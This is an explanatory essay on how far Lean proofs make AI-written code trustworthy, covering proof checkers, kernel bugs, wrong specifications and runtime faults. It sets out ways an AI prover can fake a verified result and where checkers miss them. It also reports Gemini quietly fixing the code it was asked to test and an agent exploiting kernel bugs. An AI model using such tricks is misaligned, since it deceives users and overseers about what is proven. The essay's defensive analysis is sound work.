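GasStationManager's idea that code can serve as an outline of its own proof also has some support. *P³* (2026) compares ways of planning a verified program. On Verina, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 69.8% of tasks when it planned only the program, and 74.6% when it planned the program and proof together.

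In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with finished code and had a model write only the proofs. They used a benchmark of 1,007 competition problems in the language Rust. The benchmark's creators had found that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems at the first attempt, but correct proofs for only 14%. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems to prove. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The researchers work for the company that makes the verifier, but Lean's kernel checked every proof.

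They also tested feedback more directly, using the benchmark's original verifier, Verus, instead of Lean. On the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts. The known proofs were public, so the model may have seen some in training, but that would not explain why it so often failed at first and then succeeded.

Verina is now too easy for the best systems. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 divide up the work, sometimes with more than 300 copies on one proof. It proved or disproved the statements in all 189 Verina tasks. An earlier system, Harmonic's Aristotle, had proved 160 and disproved 23, so some of the benchmark's statements are false for the code they describe.

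Ganguly and colleagues therefore made a harder set from Rust programs translated into Lean. The proofs must handle details that small Lean exercises leave out, such as numbers too large for fixed-size integers. The system proved 52.7% of the set's 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. Before the proof search, Plausible can look for counterexamples, so the prover doesn't spend time on false statements. GasStationManager proposed this order of work in 2025.

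GasStationManager worried that models would go on writing code they could not prove correct, and that users would settle for it. That worry now applies much less to single functions with a ready-made specification. Models do worse when they have to write the specification too. On the Rust benchmark, GPT-5.5 produced a correct specification for 48% of problems at the first attempt, and a correct specification, program and proof together for 5%. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how far their own success will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

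## What can still go wrong when the proof checks?

A user who relies on a checked proof still has to trust the proof checker, the specification, the compiler and runtime that turn Lean code into a working program, and any unverified code around the verified code. In 2026 people found serious faults in all four.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

A Lean file can easily compile without proving anything useful. An AI asked to prove `bigger_spec` could leave a `sorry` in a supporting theorem, which produces only a warning. It could also add an axiom that makes the proof trivial, or restate the theorem so that the result only has to be at least 0. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a proof-checking service, describes all three as common failures in AI-generated proofs.

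A malicious author can also tamper with Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted, because a Lean file can run its own code while Lean compiles it. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore sets one standard for honest authors, who may make mistakes, and a stricter one for malicious authors. The stricter standard also applies to AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

People often skip the extra checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before it counts as evidence, and nobody had yet run them systematically on this collection.

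GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify for the stricter case. It takes two compiled files. One is the target, which comes from the user and contains the specification, with `sorry` wherever the AI has work to do. The other is the AI's submission. SafeVerify then does the following:

1. It sends every definition and theorem in both files through a fresh copy of the kernel. This exposes anything that got into the submission without a kernel check.
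2. For each item in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type, which catches a restated theorem. If the user wrote a definition in full, the submission must keep it unchanged.
3. It lists the axioms behind the submission and accepts only Lean's three standard ones. A proof that still depends on a `sorry` fails here too.
4. It rejects functions that Lean's `partial` or `unsafe` labels exempt from the usual rules. Otherwise an AI could submit a function that runs forever, and a function that never returns a value never returns a wrong one.

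GasStationManager's documentation for *SafeVerify* describes a loophole in step 2. A finished definition that calls an unfinished function counts as unfinished, so the AI is allowed to change it. If the user had put the two conditions on `bigger` into a helper definition that calls `bigger`, the AI could have kept the helper's name but weakened the conditions. The user can prevent this by writing a helper that takes any function as input and doesn't mention `bigger`.

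SafeVerify also trusts every file that the submission imports, which matters for large AI-generated proofs because they often run to many files. Rute (2025) called SafeVerify "really ahead of any official Lean tool" but pointed out this limit in *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion in the Lean chat. GasStationManager replied that extending it to several files was very doable and asked for collaborators. Meanwhile, Rute suggested running the Lean developers' rechecking tool on every file, then SafeVerify on the final theorem.

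SafeVerify can also be fooled on a single file. A member of the Lean chat got it to accept a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a deliberately malformed number.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used SafeVerify in August to score language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. The models had access to a command line and could have attacked the checker, so Adamczewski put the model, the compiler and SafeVerify in three separate containers with no network access. By SafeVerify's count, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures. Adamczewski then rechecked its submissions with Comparator, a later tool from the Lean developers, and the total fell to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because the tool hit its resource limits. The score barely changed,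 but SafeVerify was more lenient in five of the seven cases, and future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

*Comparator* does much the same job with more protection. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, which limits what hostile code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the proof to a separate format for checking. It can also check the proof with a second kernel. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (2025) urged people to try the tool that December, when it was still "at best, a beta version".

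The extra protection takes time. On 1,000 real requests, Xin and colleagues measured a median of 10 seconds for SafeVerify and 96 seconds for Comparator, which failed to finish 62 of the requests within ten minutes. SafeVerify rejected 7 of the 58 proofs that Comparator accepted, all because of the way Lean names private helper definitions. Wrongly rejecting a proof is safe, but it leaves the user without a correct program.

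Neither tool can check whether the AI has answered the question usefully. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge to decide whether a conjecture is true. The AI can give the conjecture itself as the answer, then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. The AI can do the same in programming by writing an alpha-beta function that simply calls minimax.

### Bugs in the kernel

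SafeVerify and Comparator both rely on Lean's kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a kernel bug that could have been used to "prove" any statement. The bug worked even against Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

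The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug there. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, still thought a second kernel was worthwhile, because the proof had to exploit a different bug in each kernel and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was more skeptical and knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted.

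Three weeks later there were two such cases. An OpenAI agent had written two false proofs that exploited another bug in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second kernel, rejected both, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). But the same release fixed a further bug that nanoda had also failed to catch, so checking with a second kernel helps but isn't enough.

Max von Hippel and his co-authors, the critics who named GasStationManager, had expected this kind of trouble. In their LessWrong post of January 2026, they noted that the developers of Agda, another proof assistant, had logged 83 reports of false proofs, nine of them still open. They predicted more such cases as AI systems got better and had reasons to cheat. A commenter replied that Lean was weak against hostile proofs because its developers had put too little effort into the problem, not because it was fundamentally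 difficult.

According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean now comes with four extra kernels and one command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, but a false proof now has to get past every one of these kernels.

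GasStationManager's claim about hallucination still holds despite kernel bugs if it is limited to code that has passed an up-to-date checker. An AI is very unlikely to trigger a kernel bug by mistake. The Collatz bug, for instance, was reachable only through code that bypassed Lean's normal front end. Kernel bugs are a bigger problem for the safety argument, because a hostile AI might find the next one before the developers do.

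### Proving the wrong theorem

Extra kernels don't help if the theorem states the wrong thing. Von Hippel and co-authors, who work on AI-written verified software, argue that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code. One of their examples is a proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's behavior. If the proof assumes that the program always finishes, it may be basically useless, because that excludes the programs most likely to cause trouble.

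The AI can also prove or test something easier than the user asked for. The critics gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked for a property-based test. Gemini corrected the function while copying it, tested the corrected version and reported a pass. SafeVerify would catch this change in Lean if the target contained the faulty function in full. It could not catch the bad assumption in the first example if the user had put that assumption in the target.

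A checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, but it does not make the code hallucination-free. If the specification is as incomplete as some of those in FVAPPS, a wrong program could have a valid proof and still be a hallucination in GasStationManager's sense.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how small the error can be. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis deliberately wrote a misleading Lean version that used subtraction instead of an exact equation. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore passed as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 up. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem as written is true.

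Checking a few values exposes this error, since 3 + 3 is not 20. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, reported that property-based testing was surprisingly better at finding faults in AI-written Lean specifications than symbolic methods, which reason about the logical formula itself instead of trying particular values. Testing can also reveal a specification that applies to no inputs. If a theorem begins "for every x that is both above 0 and below 0", any program satisfies it, and a testing tool will find no inputs to try.

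Rute suggested testing definitions inside Lean by proving small theorems that pin down what each definition means. These could cover both right answers that a specification must accept and wrong ones that it must reject. An AI can write the proofs, so the user only has to read the examples, which is much easier than reading the full specification. The method still depends on picking examples that matter.

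Automatic translation into Lean is another risk. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not correspond to the written proof. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general.

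Most of this does little to weaken GasStationManager's proposal. A programmer with the right theorem doesn't care whether its proof follows a written argument. The impossibility result covers mathematical text in general, so a translator could still handle a request to sort a list. But no translator can be perfect, so a user of the planned autoformalization feature would still have to check the specification.

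### Does it help to write the software in Lean?

Von Hippel and co-authors describe verifying existing software either by translating it into the proof assistant, using a formal account of the original language, or by rewriting it there by hand or with AI. Either way, someone has to show that the Lean version behaves like the program people run. An AI may simplify the code in the process, and the bugs may have been in the complicated parts it changed.

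A third way is to write the software in Lean from the start, as a commenter on the post pointed out. Then only the Lean compiler could make the program differ from what was proved, and every language has compiler bugs. GasStationManager proposes this approach, so the critics' point about translation doesn't apply to the core of the proposal.

The authors agreed that this would simplify things greatly, but doubted that people would do it. They expected casual AI-assisted programmers to stay with Python and TypeScript, which are easier for beginners to review, are better covered in models' training and have many more libraries. If they are right, the proposal works but covers only a small part of the world's software. GasStationManager's demo app is an attempt to make Lean easy enough for those programmers to adopt.

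The critics' objection about axioms is weaker here. The axiom of choice lets a proof show that something exists without giving a way to compute it. An AI might use it in a proof that was supposed to yield a working algorithm, and SafeVerify would allow this because choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms. But in GasStationManager's scheme the program is separate from its proof, so the proof can use choice without affecting how the program runs. If the AI used choice to define the program itself, Lean could not compile it, and the user would notice immediately.

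### lean-zip and the runtime bug

Lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, has had unusually thorough testing of what its proofs don't cover. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the project. The AI wrote a readable version of the compression format, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems. The main theorem is that decompression restores the original data at every compression level. At first it covered only data smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes). De Moura attributed the size limit to how the AI had built the proof, and a later version lets the caller set the limit.

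In his March talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described the code as proved correct "for every possible input". That overstates the result, partly because of the size limit but mainly because the theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself has produced. Most files that a decompressor opens come from other programs, and a few come from attackers. The theorem would hold even if lean-zip used a private format that no other software could read. The evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib came from the tests.

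*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip that spring by fuzzing, or running the program on huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up when it learned that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code. This is strong evidence, because zlib implementations in C have a long history of such errors.

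Claude found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, and attackers can sometimes use one to take control. The runtime added a few bytes to the size of each memory request. If the request was enormous, the total was too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped around to a tiny one, so the runtime set aside far too little memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 until the developers fixed it on 14 April in *Lean 4.29.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026).

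No theorem about lean-zip would have ruled this out. A Lean proof is about a program as a mathematical function, and it applies to the running code only if the compiler and runtime execute that function correctly. Lean's official kernel runs on the same runtime, so these bugs can also affect proof checking. One that the developers fixed in August could corrupt the kernel's memory and lead to a false proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a fault in a low-level text function.

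De Moura's answer is a copy of con-leche written in Rust, whose compiler and runtime are different and very unlikely to share the same bug. This protects the proof check but not the user's own program, which still runs on Lean's ordinary runtime.

The running program can also differ from the proved one more directly. Lean lets a programmer attach a faster replacement to a function. The compiled program then uses the replacement, while the theorems still describe the original. SafeVerify doesn't check for this because it is hard to detect in compiled files. GasStationManager's Arena website scans the source code for it separately. Anyone who uses SafeVerify on code they intend to run needs a similar scan, because a hostile AI could otherwise prove a function correct and have the program run a different one.

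The fuzzing also found a fault in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives. If a 156-byte file listed its contents as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The AI had never proved anything about the archive reader. Like the runtime bug, this fault limits the claim of hallucination-free code but doesn't refute it, because the compression code still did what its theorem required. A further theorem could have covered the archive reader by requiring it to compare the stated size with the file's actual size before reserving memory, as the standard `unzip` program does.
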